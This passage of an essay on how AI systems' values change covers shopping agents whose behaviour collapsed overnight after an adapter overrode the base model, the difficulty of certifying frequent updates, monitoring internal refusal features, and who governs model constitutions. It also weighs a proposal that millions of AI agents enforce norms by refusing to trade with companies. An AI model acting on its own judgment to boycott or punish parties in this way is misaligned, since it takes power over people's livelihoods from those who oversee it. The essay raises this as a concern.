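Logs are more useful for finding a cause than for predicting an effect. After an overnight collapse like those of Kongsilp's shopping agents, a record of what the agents learned that night would help narrow down the cause, but few people reading it beforehand would have expected such a large change.

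Separating the parts is difficult. Kongsilp's adapter left the original model unchanged, but the agent's behaviour still collapsed because the adapter could override the model.

Repeated certification would have to keep pace with updates. If a full evaluation took a week and a company released a version every five hours, about 33 more versions would appear before the results did. Regulators might have to approve a range of permitted changes or make the company wait. The essay expresses hope that researchers will one day monitor a model's internal mechanisms instead. If they knew of 50 features that produce refusals, they could check those after every update. The tools for tracking such features as a model learns do not exist yet.

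### Who decides, how fast, and what can be undone

Few of these writers think an AI system's values should stay fixed. They differ more over who should be able to change them. Developers currently decide what goes into a model's constitution and when to release a new version. Hadfield would give much of that power to institutions that answer to the public. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a society revises a written constitution through repeated public participation. Learning directly from approval gives influence to whoever uses the system or complains the most, unless the developer corrects for this.

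AI systems might also gain influence over institutions. An audience member at Hadfield's talk worried that institutions would care less about people's welfare once AI could do work that now requires people. Hadfield replied that an AI can follow an institution's rules without sitting on its juries or voting. But the Knight paper also proposes that AI agents help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with companies that break the law. Millions of agents could ruin a company by refusing to trade with it, so enforcement alone would give them considerable power. Both sides can only predict how institutions would respond to such agents.

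How quickly a value should change probably depends on the value. An assistant may need to learn a new public health rule within days, but its refusal to help build biological weapons should not weaken because users dislike it. Hadfield also stresses stability, because people can't plan if the rules might change daily. A legislature can require seat belts without reopening every other law, and a developer could revise one instruction without changing the rest of a model, though this is much easier with written rules than with weights.

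Reversibility matters partly because nobody knows which changes will turn out to be mistakes. Deleting a note or restoring an earlier model can undo some changes, but neither can recall copies of a publicly downloadable model or reverse the effects on people who have already changed their minds.
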